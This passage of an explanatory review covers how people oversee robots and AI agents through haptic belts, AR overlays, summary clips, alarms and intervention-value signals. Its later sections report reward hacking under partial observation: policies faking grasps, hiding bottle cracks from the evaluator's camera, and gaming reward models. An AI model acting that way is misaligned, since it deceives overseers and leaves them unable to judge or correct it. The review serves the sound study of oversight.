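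If those errors are normally distributed, a wearer choosing between eight directions would be right almost every time at the front and back, and about 90% of the time at the sides. That is accurate enough to show which of eight screens needs attention, but not which of two neighbouring boxes the arm has chosen.

Walking by the belt is slower than walking by sight. In *Guiding locomotion with a vibrotactile belt* (2026), Warren, Ruiz and colleagues had 16 people walk to pairs of targets in virtual reality, guided by either sight or the belt. With the belt, their paths were only about 10% longer, but they took 65% more time (31.8 seconds against 19.3). Speeding up the pulses near the target didn't help them stop closer to it. Both Brown experiments were aimed at people with impaired vision and neither involved a robot, so the results show how well people perceive direction but not how well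 they oversee a machine.

Touch seems most useful where the wearer isn't looking. Fischer, Ganelin and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of Precision and Accuracy for Combined Visual and Haptic Localization*, asked 16 people to locate brief flashes, vibrations on a vest, or both together. The standard model predicts that combining the senses gives a variance of

σ² = σ_V²σ_H² / (σ_V² + σ_H²)

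where σ_V and σ_H are the spreads for sight and touch. If sight is accurate to 4 degrees and touch to 8, together they reach 3.6, which is hardly an improvement. If both are accurate to 8 degrees, together they reach 5.7. In the experiment, the combination was significantly more accurate for signals outside the direct field of view. The participants only located signals and had no robot to watch or steer.

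The AeroHaptix jacket applies directional touch to steering a drone. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AeroHaptix*, placed 32 motors around the upper body. For each obstacle, the software works out the command u_safe that is closest to the operator's command u but keeps the drone outside a safety margin. If the two differ, the motor that points most nearly towards the obstacle vibrates with intensity

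I = K‖u_safe − u‖

where K is a constant. The jacket therefore stays still when the drone is passing an obstacle safely, and vibrates in several places if the command would bring it too close to several obstacles.

Twelve operators flew a simulated drone through 50-metre tunnels, each containing 15 obstacles. They crashed less often when wearing a jacket that let them feel obstacles than when they had no feedback. A joystick that pushed back against unsafe commands also reduced collisions. When questioned during pauses in the simulation, operators reported feeling more obstacles through the jacket than through the joystick. The joystick could push in only one direction at a time, so the jacket's advantage may come from conveying several obstacles at once rather than from where people felt the signal.

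Operators had about three times as many collisions when flying sideways or upwards, where the forward-facing camera couldn't show what was coming. The jacket should help most there, but the effect of the feedback didn't differ significantly by direction, and 12 people may be too few to detect such a difference. The simulator also supplied the exact position of every obstacle. Other designs may not bring the same benefit. *Design and characterization of a vibrotactile haptic feedback system for drone operators*, a student thesis, reports that most users preferred a vibrating vest but did not perform significantly better with it.

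For an overseer, the software could replace u with the policy's own command, so that a vibration on the left would mean the machine was steering into something on the left. Nobody in these experiments used a jacket that way.

### When the drawing is wrong

Rosen and colleagues noticed that the headset in the collision experiment drifted by several centimetres over long use. Small errors in rotation have a similar effect. If R is off by one degree, a path three metres away appears about 5 cm out of place. That hardly matters for a drone in an open room, but in a crowded bin it can move the outline from the box the arm has chosen to the one beside it. Because the misplaced outline looks as definite as a correct one, the overseer may approve a wrong pick or stop a right one.

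People can also misread a drawing that is in the right place. Four of the people who saw panels running from Pepper's eyes to the table thought they showed what the robot could see, when they marked what it could not see. These four still rated their confidence at 6.5 out of 7 on average. Wang, Phatak and colleagues attribute the mistake partly to the headset's clear lenses, which can add light to a scene but can't block it, so the objects behind the panels stayed visible and seemed lit up.

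An overlay on video replaces the pixels beneath it, so a thick path can cover the crushed corner of a carton that the overseer needs to see. Unless the software compares the depth of each drawn point with the depth of the scene, it will also draw a path in front of objects that the arm will pass behind. Headsets need the same check for solid objects, which is why the Pepper display included an invisible model of the robot's head to hide the parts of the drawing behind it. The headset's window was only 43 degrees wide, so participants had to sit 3.3 metres away to see the drawings in full. A warning outside that window would be invisible, which is one argument for adding a belt.

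Finally, the robot may abandon the plan shown in the drawing. The arm in the collision experiment had a complete path before it moved, and in normal use the system waits for a person to approve the path. People took 12 seconds to judge each one. By then, an arm run by a vision-language-action model would have replaced its short plan several times. CoRI's developers report the same limitation, saying it doesn't yet support policies that keep recomputing short movements.

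A designer could draw only the movements the robot is committed to, but that might leave the overseer less than a second of warning. Drawing the whole run, with the uncommitted part faded, gives more warning but includes movements that may never happen. Pausing the arm before a risky movement would give the overseer time to inspect the path, though it would reduce throughput. The inspection is useful only if the arm then follows the path it has shown.

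## How much can a summary signal leave out?

In the collision experiment, people took 12 seconds to judge each path the headset drew. Someone overseeing 20 arms can't spend that long on every pick, so most of what they receive has to be a summary signal that condenses the arms' internal state. A summary can leave out any fact that wouldn't change what the overseer does, but the designer has to work out in advance which facts those are.

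| Summary | Example at the bin | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | "62%" | What might go wrong, and whether stopping would help |
| Alarm | A beep when the score passes a threshold | How far past the threshold the score is |
| Current goal | An outline around the blue box | The other boxes the arm nearly chose |
| One-line report | "Picking the blue box, weak suction" | Any fault the software has no wording for |
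| Selected clips | Five short videos of earlier picks | What the arm is doing now |

The people who tested goal displays operated robots. Most of the others judged recordings, advice or alarms without steering a robot, and in one experiment the overseer was a computer program.

### Clips of a policy's most telling moments

An overseer who knows where a policy is weak can pay attention at the right times. Watching the robot at work is a slow way to learn this, because most moments are routine. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed picking out the moments that matter automatically. Their method uses the policy's own estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. The importance of a state is

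I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum are over the available actions. Suppose a good pick is worth 1 and a dropped bottle −1. While an empty gripper travels back to the bin, the best movement might have a value of 0.90 and the worst 0.85, so the importance is 0.05. When the gripper is holding a bottle over a hard floor, keeping hold might be worth 0.90 and letting go −1, so the importance is 1.90.

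The algorithm builds a summary of five clips as follows:

1. Run the policy in simulation, computing the importance of each state.
2. Add a state to the summary if there is room, or if it is more important than the least important state already there, which it then replaces.
3. Save the states around it as a clip, so that viewers see the context. Each clip has 40 states, ten of which follow the important one.
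4. Skip the next 50 states before considering another, so that clips don't overlap.

If the most important moments are all alike, the five clips will be too. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary and replaces that state if the new one is more important.

Amir and Amir tested the clips on three Pac-Man players trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Forty people watched clips of two players at a time, with the scores hidden, and earned a bonus for choosing the better one. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 2.4 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, and 12 times higher than with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were misleading because the best player seemed to take more risks early in the game. In a second experiment with 48 people, the diverse version raised the odds about fourfold on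 the hardest comparison but made no significant difference on the other two.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When they compared the 400-game player with the 2,000-game player, they picked the better one more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it has left out.

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) tested whether similar clips help people decide when to take control. They defined a critical state as one where the best action is much better than the average action. Sixty people learned about two simulated driving policies, one of which crashed slightly more often and failed in some simple traffic situations. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in new scenes. Those who had seen ten critical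 states from each policy were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse one. Those who had seen a minute of ordinary driving, or random moments, did not distinguish between the policies in this way. However, seeing critical states also made people less inclined to take control from either policy, so they could fail to intervene in some cases where the worse one needed it.

A policy may also fail to identify a situation as critical, in which case no clip of it appears. In an earlier test, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues showed 72 people hand-made sets of critical states from the video game Pong. Including a clip of a wrong move significantly reduced trust in the policy. Leaving out a critical state did not significantly reduce trust, although people showed a weak tendency to take control more often. To catch such an omission in a driverless car, an overseer would have to notice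 that none of the clips showed it stopping for a pedestrian.

*I Don't Think So* (2021) reports that HIGHLIGHTS clips of two agents can look similar even if one agent is far more capable, because both may behave alike in the moments that matter most. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found that people generalise from clips in different ways depending on the context, and that clips can work better when the selection method matches how viewers generalise. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) reports a trend towards learners remembering a robot's policy better when lessons included mistakes and asked them to explain the policy to themselves.

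A language model can also write the summary. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) converted 50 runs of each agent in a simple grid world into text and had GPT-4 Turbo describe the agent's habits. Of 192 people, 75.5% preferred the written summary to HIGHLIGHTS clips, but their accuracy in matching a summary to the right agent did not differ significantly between the two formats. Six researchers in the field judged about 82% of the written points correct, with partial matches counted as half. One summary described an agent as frequently checking for nearby walls, but none of the experts who reviewed that summary had seen the agent do this.

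The HIGHLIGHTS formula needs Q-values, which a model such as π0.5 doesn't produce because it is trained to imitate recorded movements. To use HIGHLIGHTS on the warehouse arm, the developer would have to train a separate model to estimate the Q-values. If that estimate were wrong about which moments were dangerous, the clips would leave out the moments the overseer most needed to see.

### One goal or all of them

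Clips prepare an overseer before a shift, but they don't show which box the arm is reaching for now, and an overseer can easily miss that from video alone. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) describes an online experiment in which people watched a robot move objects, then bet money either on its next attempt or on a coin toss. Picking the wrong object or putting it in the wrong place damaged the robot's perceived reliability less than dropping an object or freezing did. Viewers mistook some of the wrong picks for successes.

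Showing the goal would expose such mistakes, but a robot may be weighing several goals at once. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi et al., 2026) tested whether people do better when they can see all of them. Twenty-five operators used a game controller to share control of a robot arm. The robot used their joystick movements and a camera on the arm to guess which object they wanted. Like SPIRIT, it blended its own command with theirs, but it gave its own command more weight when it was more confident in its guess. A confident wrong guess therefore pulled the arm away from the object the person wanted.

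The team compared four displays:

- **Sparse visual:** a box on a screen around the robot's best guess.
- **Rich visual:** a box around every candidate, with its name and probability, coloured from red (low) to green (high).
- **Sparse spoken:** the name of the best guess, spoken whenever it changed.
- **Rich spoken:** the name and probability of every candidate above 40%.

Participants also used the robot's help with no display and steered the arm without help. They did two tasks in each condition. In the simpler task, they put bottles and condiments on two shelves. In the other, they picked three items out of a cluttered group of six and put them in the correct recycling bins.

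All four displays significantly increased the share of time in which the robot's guess matched the person's actual goal, compared with no display. They also significantly reduced the number of times the guess changed. The displays didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure. Preferences varied much more:

| Preferred condition | Shelving | Cluttered sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Rich visual | 52% | 16% |
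| Sparse visual | 24% | 48% |
| Sparse spoken | 12% | 16% |
| Rich spoken | 0% | 8% |
| Robot's help, no display | 8% | 4% |
| No help from the robot | 4% | 8% |

One participant liked seeing the probabilities in the shelving task but said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Only the sparse visual display significantly increased trust, and only in the sorting task, where the average rating was 5.52 out of 7, compared with 4.56 without a display.

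These operators already knew which object they wanted. Once they saw that the robot had guessed the cup instead of the bottle, they could push the joystick towards the bottle, whatever probability the robot had assigned to the cup. The rich displays therefore added little that could change what people did. With 25 participants, though, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

An overseer has less to gain from a goal display than these operators did. Part of the improvement came from people adjusting their joystick movements until the robot inferred their goal correctly, which an overseer doesn't do. The robot was also inferring a person's intention, whereas a warehouse arm has been given an instruction and may be pursuing a different goal. Showing alternative goals would help an overseer most when two are almost tied, because the arm may be about to switch. A designer could show the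 second goal only in those cases.

### Spoken and written reports

The rich spoken display was the least popular of the four. A typical message used 21 words to give probabilities for two objects. That takes about eight seconds to say at an ordinary pace, so the robot might have changed its guess before the message ended. Some participants still preferred short spoken updates because they could keep their eyes on the arm.

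A report can be shorter still, like the yes-or-no question put to a robotaxi's remote assistant, or much longer, explaining the reasons behind a plan. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested reasons and confidence labels on 131 students, whose task resembled that of an overseer who approves plans. On each of 200 simulated missions, software recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles, and the student accepted the recommendation or chose the other vehicle. The software was right 75% of the time.

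In half of the missions, graphs showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. Participants could compare the graphs with the map to spot a condition the software had missed. Among those who saw no confidence labels, the graphs reduced the rejection of good recommendations from 15% to 9%. But participants rejected bad recommendations about equally often with the graphs (73%) and without them (72%). This means an overseer would intervene needlessly less often but would not catch more errors. Correct decisions also took about a second less on average with the graphs.

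About half of the participants also saw a label, "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", on each recommendation. The labels were accurate, in that 90% of the "highly confident" recommendations were right, compared with 60% of the "somewhat confident" ones. Yet people who saw the labels made no better decisions overall than people who didn't. They accepted more of the recommendations labeled "highly confident", including more of the bad ones. They rejected 64% of bad recommendations with that label, compared with 74% of those labeled "somewhat confident".

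The label's limited value makes sense, because even "somewhat confident" recommendations were right more often than not, so someone who relied on the label alone would have accepted them all. The label could improve decisions only by prompting people to check the less certain recommendations more carefully. People did spend longer on those, but they didn't get significantly better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

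Reports can also change how much people trust a robot without helping them judge it. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) asked people to either send out a delivery robot by itself or steer it, while they also did another task. Long explanations were best at restoring trust after a failure, but denials were best at preventing its loss. A company that chose its robot's reports by their effect on trust might therefore choose reports that deny the robot's mistakes.

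### When most alarms are false

An alarm leaves out more than a report does, and the rarity of failures makes it harder to interpret. Suppose, as an illustration, that 1 pick in 200 fails. An alarm goes off before 90% of the failures, but also on 5% of the good picks. Out of 10,000 picks:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed picks | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good picks | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |
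| Total | 543 | 9,457 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 543 alarms are real, or about 8%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(failure | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.005) / (0.90 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995) ≈ 0.083

The same alarm would be much more likely to be real on a less reliable robot. If 4% of picks failed, as in the Mercedes-Benz pilot, 43% of alarms would be real. As a robot improves, a larger share of its alarms are false, even if the detector hasn't changed. To make half the alarms real at a failure rate of 1 in 200, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45%.

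If 20 arms each make 500 picks an hour, these 543 alarms arrive within an hour. Plus One's crew chiefs take six seconds to answer a request, and at that rate answering every alarm would take 54 minutes. An overseer with other work to do would have to ignore some of them.

People tend to ignore alarms in proportion to how often the alarms are false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and sounded alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were real. The experiment didn't test alarms as unreliable as those in the warehouse example. But if an overseer there behaved the same way and couldn't tell real alarms from false ones, they would answer about 8% of alarms and catch about 4 of the 50 failures,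 even though the detector catches 90% of them.

Matching the rate in this way is a poor strategy when the alarms all look alike. If the benefit of preventing a failure is more than about 12 times the burden of responding to an alarm, the overseer should answer every alarm, and otherwise none. People ignore fewer alarms when they can check them against other information, but heavy workloads weaken that effect. Evidence from driving is also mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warnings, and some earlier simulator studies found similar compliance at different false alarm rates.

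Only about 1 in 1,900 picks fails when the warehouse alarm is silent, so silence is far more informative than an alarm. An overseer could reasonably stop watching the silent picks, but would then miss the five failures the detector didn't catch.

### Failure risk and the value of intervening

Even if every alarm were real, the overseer wouldn't know whether stopping the arm would help. One carton might already be sliding out of the gripper, and will probably fall whether or not the arm stops. The arm might be holding another carton off-centre, and the overseer could make it put the carton down and grip it again. In this example, a good pick scores 1, a failed pick scores −1, and using the overseer's time subtracts 0.05.

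| | Sliding carton | Off-centre carton |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure if the arm continues | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of failure if the overseer intervenes | 80% | 5% |
| Value of continuing | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| Value of intervening | −0.65 | 0.85 |
| Gain from intervening | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Rule based on risk (intervene above 50%) | Intervene | Leave it |
| Rule based on gain (intervene if positive) | Leave it | Intervene |

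The rule based on risk gets both cartons wrong. Lowering its threshold to 25% would save the off-centre carton, but the overseer would still waste time on the sliding one. No threshold could pick out only the off-centre carton, because the sliding one has a higher risk. Better calibration wouldn't help either, since it changes the risk figures without changing their order.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, turn this argument into a test for any summary signal. If Q_i(h) is the expected value of intervening after a history of events h, and Q_c(h) is the value of continuing, the gain is

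τ(h) = Q_i(h) − Q_c(h)

A failure score describes only what happens if the machine continues. Zhang and colleagues call a summary g sufficient for control if someone who sees only g can always choose a best action. When it isn't sufficient, the loss is

E[max Q_a(h)] − E[max E(Q_a(h) | g)]

where each maximum is over the possible actions a. The first term is the average result of choosing with full knowledge of the history, and the second is the best average result of choosing from the summary alone.

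They tested this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where language models do chores by issuing text commands such as "open" and "heat". The overseer was a program that could let the agent continue, hand over to an expert planner, or quit. To find out what each option would have achieved, the researchers replayed a run up to a chosen moment and tried all three from there. Success scored 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, with small deductions for each step and for handing over. They measured regret, which is how far, on average, the program's choice scored below the best of the three options.

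The team then trained models on the same information about each run, changing only what the models learned to predict:

| What the signal predicts | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail | 0.51 |
| The value of letting the agent continue | 0.45 |
| Whether handing over will succeed | 0.12 |
| The value of handing over | 0.09 |
| The values of both continuing and handing over | 0.07 |

A single number was enough to remove most of the regret, as long as it described the intervention. The failure score ranked a randomly chosen failure above a success 74% of the time, but when it exceeded 0.7, handing over was the best option in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. In a related test, recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its regret at 0.318.

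The team also ran a live test on 300 new household tasks, where a program could hand a task over to a stronger language model, GPT-5.4. A program that acted on predicted failure handed over 48% of tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A program trained on the results of interventions handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. This comparison is less controlled than the one in the table, because the better program also had more information about each run. That program's average score was 0.02, barely higher than the −0.01 it would have scored by quitting every task after one step.

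The benefit depends on having an effective intervention. In a simulated science laboratory, where an expert could take over for a few steps, regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169. On two sets of written questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer, regret fell by less than 0.03. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language-model agents. Even perfect failure prediction would raise their success rate by at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because interrupting an agent mid-task can cause errors.

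For a warehouse arm, the value of intervening also depends on whether the overseer can respond in time, which was impossible with the fast suction leak. Training such a signal would be harder than in ALFWorld, because a real drop can't be replayed to learn whether stopping the arm would have saved the bottle. A developer would need a realistic simulator or an estimate of the benefit from past interventions.

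*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach with a robot exploring tunnel-like spaces. A remote supervisor could help by marking a point for it to drive to. The usual alert went off when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or hadn't explored anything new in 10 seconds. The team trained an alternative on 134 simulated missions to call for help when a person was likely to improve matters. As part of its training, it predicted how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention.

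In simulation and in tests with people supervising a real robot, the learned alerts made exploration more efficient and reduced unnecessary calls. They also helped novices without making experts perform worse. But the training compared progress before and after each intervention, so progress that the robot would have made anyway could be attributed to the supervisor. It also rewarded an alert if nobody responded and the robot stayed stuck, even though a response might not have freed it.

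## What goes wrong when a machine is trained by an overseer who sees only part?

Developers also use people's judgements to train robots. If those people see only part of what happens, training can produce a robot that only appears to succeed. Some of the studies below tested a few people, who judged results but didn't steer anything, so they were closer to overseers than to operators. In the other studies, a simulated person or a vision-language model judged the results.

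### The hand in front of the object

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's judgements of video clips to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Similar overlays are used in live supervision, but these were added to improve the training feedback. The post gives no figures for how often the robot faked a grasp.

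Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each moment a score. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

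P(1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The policy then learns by trial and error to maximise its score from the reward model. With 700 comparisons by people, this method did nearly as well as training on the true reward in simulated robot tasks. But the team had first removed the penalties for large joint forces from those tasks, because a person watching a video can't see force.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, attribute the grasping illusion to the single viewpoint. White lines fixed it in that scene, but newer judges still make similar errors. According to *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robot data, gave full marks to a robot that was meant to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, asked a vision-language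 model whether a simulated arm had placed a cube in a tray. When the gripper was still holding the cube above the tray's rim, the model accepted it as placed in 0 of 160 cases. When the gripper held the cube below the rim, which hid the gap under the cube from a low camera, the model accepted it in 148 of 160.

### Why training rewards appearances

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this kind of training does when the evaluator has a partial view. Let s now stand for everything that happens in one run, and z = f(s) for what the evaluator sees of it. The argument goes as follows:

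1. Each run has a true value G(s), which is how good the evaluator would consider it if they knew everything.
2. The evaluator sees only z, and has a belief B(s′ | z) about how likely each possible run s′ is, given what they saw.
3. They score the run by averaging the true value over the runs they consider possible: G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | z) · G(s′).
4. When they compare two runs, they usually choose the one with the higher G_obs.
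5. The training software assumes they saw everything, so it treats G_obs as the true value.
6. The policy therefore learns to maximise J_obs, its average apparent value, instead of J, its average true value.

The evaluator can be wrong in either direction. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which they overestimate a policy's runs, counting accurate and underestimated runs as zero, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

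J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

A policy can raise its apparent value by doing better work, by increasing the overestimates or by reducing the underestimates. Lang and colleagues define two failures, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better than the best policy, and the evaluator overestimates it more. Hiding a fault is the typical case.
- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the policy less, but its true value is lower. Typically, the policy has spent too much effort proving that it did well.

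Deceptive inflation doesn't require any intention to deceive. A policy meets the definition if it scores well by causing false beliefs.

The main theorem is that if training selects a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The selected policy has a higher J_obs than the best policy but a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This requires a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which is overjustification.

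The theorem assumes that a given run always looks the same to the evaluator, that feedback is unlimited, and that training finds the policy with the highest apparent value. It also assumes that people average over possibilities as in step 3, with some randomness in their choices. People don't reason so neatly, but Lang and colleagues expect the practical problems to be at least as bad. The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly from that, because their average estimate would then be correct.

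Lang and colleagues tested the theory on a toy software agent with a simulated evaluator. The agent could install a program normally or suppress its error messages. It switched between the two at the level of evaluator suspicion the theory predicted.

### An illustration with one camera

Suppose the warehouse arm packs glass bottles, and one in five cracks in the gripper. The arm's wrist camera records every crack. The evaluator sees only the picture from a fixed camera in front of the crate, and the arm can turn a bottle so that the crack faces away from it. All the numbers in this example are invented:

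- Packing an intact bottle is worth 10.
- Packing a cracked bottle is worth −20, because it leaks over the order.
- Putting a cracked bottle in the reject tray is worth 0.
- Rotating an intact bottle in front of the camera before packing it proves that it is sound, but the lost time reduces its value from 10 to 7.

The best policy packs the intact bottles without rotating them and rejects the cracked ones, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 per bottle.

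Let q be the evaluator's suspicion, meaning the probability they assign to a hidden crack when they see a packed bottle that the arm didn't rotate. They score such a bottle at

10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q

If this is more than 7, which requires q to be below 10%, training favours packing intact bottles without rotating them. If it is more than 0, which requires q to be below 33%, training favours packing cracked bottles with the crack hidden.

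| Suspicion | Intact bottles | Cracked bottles | Apparent value | True value | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pack | Pack, crack hidden | 8.5 | 4.0 | Deceptive inflation |
| 20% | Rotate, then pack | Pack, crack hidden | 6.4 | 1.6 | Both |
| 50% | Rotate, then pack | Reject | 5.6 | 5.6 | Overjustification |

No level of suspicion in the evaluator leads the arm to the best policy. An evaluator who trusts the arm completely rewards it for hiding cracks, and one who is very suspicious makes it waste time on every good bottle. Moderate suspicion gives the worst result, because the arm wastes time on good bottles and still hides cracks.

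Learning from experience doesn't necessarily help the evaluator. At 5% suspicion, one in five packed bottles is cracked. If the evaluator discovers this and raises their suspicion to 20%, further training produces the behavior in the middle row, where every bottle the arm packs without rotating is cracked.

If a second camera covers the back of the crate, the evaluator can see every crack. An intact bottle then scores 10 without being rotated and a cracked one scores −20, so training produces the best policy, whatever the evaluator suspected before.

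A second camera still helps even if it has a blind spot. Suppose one cracked bottle in ten has its crack in the base, where neither camera can see it, and the evaluator thinks a bottle that looks sound has a 5% chance of being cracked. The arm then packs the bottles that look sound, including those with cracked bases, and rejects the other cracked ones, so the true value is 7.6. But every cracked bottle that reaches a customer now has a crack that the cameras can't detect.

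### Seeing the fault but not its cause

Feedback can also fail when the evaluator judges the result correctly, unlike in that example. *The Observability Gap* (Wang and Wang, 2026) found this with an AI agent that wrote code to build 3D scenes, placing trees and cars around a house. One person looked at the rendered pictures, not the code, and commented on what was wrong. A scene succeeded if all the objects were present, touched the ground, had plausible sizes and didn't overlap.

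Three groups of ten runs used increasingly detailed instructions, but no run produced a fully successful scene. The scenes often met the other criteria but always failed the one on overlaps.

In the clearest case, the agent's code tested each new object for collisions with everything in the scene, including the ground. Every tree touches the ground, so the code rejected every position until it ran out of time. The person saw no trees or cars and reported them missing. The agent's rewritten code placed the objects but no longer checked for collisions with the house, and some of them overlapped. When the person reported the overlap, the agent restored the check against everything, and the trees and cars disappeared again.

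Wang and Wang argue that many internal faults can produce the same visible symptom, so describing the symptom doesn't identify the fault. At the warehouse, "it dropped the carton" could mean a worn suction cup, a bad estimate of the carton's weight or a grip too far from its centre. If the cup is worn but the policy adjusts its grip instead, it may start failing in a different way.

To test this explanation, Wang and Wang added an instruction to leave the ground out of the collision checks. In three new tests, the agent produced successful scenes within three cycles of feedback. This suggests that the agent could write the code but lacked the diagnosis. However, the instruction supplied the answer to this fault, and the other groups had stopped after two cycles. The study also had only one evaluator and one task, with no robot. It doesn't show that an intermediate display, such as a list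 of failed collision checks, would have been enough, though they propose testing that.

### Allowing for what the evaluator believes

One remedy is to stop the training software from assuming that the evaluator saw everything. If the software has a model of what people believe when they see a given picture, it can infer the values behind their scores. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their software examples. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three of the four, though the team attributes one of those successes to luck.

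Even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough to infer the evaluator's values. Suppose that the arm never rotates bottles, and that the evaluator scores every packed bottle at 4, believing there is a 20% chance that it is cracked. That score fits the true values of 10 for an intact bottle and −20 for a cracked one, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. But it also fits values of 0 for an intact bottle and 20 for a cracked one, since 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 4. More feedback of the same kind can't show which values are right, and a policy trained on the second set would crack bottles on purpose. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty ambiguity. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

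Nobody can list a person's beliefs about every possible run of a real robot. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest modelling beliefs about fewer things, namely features such as whether the robot is holding the object. In the 2017 case, if the software knew that the evaluator believed the hand was grasping the object, it could attribute the evaluator's approval to grasping rather than hovering. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to estimate such beliefs, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested it on a robot.

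### More views and other sensors

Giving the overseer more information is simpler than modelling its beliefs, and the evidence for it is better. In another experiment, Guan and colleagues let a vision-language model choose which of a simulated arm's attempts to use for further training. They then required the model to approve each accepted attempt again from another camera angle. This raised the arm's final success rate in seven of eight settings, including one where it rose from 75.6% to 94.0%.

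Raising the model's threshold for accepting an attempt from the same picture was less reliable than adding the second view. In some settings it worked about as well, but in one stacking task it reduced final success from 91.4% to 72.8% because it also rejected many good attempts that the arm could have learned from.

The best extra sensor depends on the fault. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, studied simulated runs that the robot's own check had wrongly recorded as successes. When one arm passed a cube to another, a detector that used only the arms' joint movements caught 97% of these false successes. When the arms had to insert a peg into a socket, it caught only 65%, compared with 94% for a detector that used a camera image. The figures for joint movements are probably too high for real robots, because the simulator added no sensor noise and some of the differences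 the detector relied on were around one part in a thousand.

### Checking afterwards

Collecting complete information about every run may be too expensive, but a developer could collect it for a sample. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements based on full information with many based on a partial view. Careful people need to make the full-information judgements, since tired overseers may approve too readily.

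A sample taken early in training can soon become outdated. In their main experiment, Guan and colleagues trained the tray policy only on attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. The vision-language model recorded its verdicts but did not influence training, so the policy could not have learned to fool it.

| | Before training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful placements | 66.8% | 97.0% |
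| Runs that ended with the cube still held above the tray floor | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of those runs that the model accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted failures of this kind, as a share of all runs | 5.0% | 0.9% |

Training made the robot much better, and fewer bad placements got past the model. But the remaining failures were harder to detect, because more of them had the cube below the rim. An auditor checking runs at random would have found a missed failure about once every 20 runs before training and about once every 116 during it. Developers would need to look specifically for failures near the edge of what the camera can show.

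The result comes from one judge, one camera angle and a simple scripted controller. The controller used the same height settings for releasing the cube and for holding on to it, so learning to release the cube lower probably also lowered the failures. A neural network might not have this link.

### When a new signal becomes the target

Any signal added to help an evaluator can lose its value once training rewards it. Dharna and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, often summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

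A robot trained by an overseer with a partial view can make a particular mistake more often even as its success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera frames. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures also rose, by 10.9 points. When they instead rewarded the arm when the simulator recorded the task as complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

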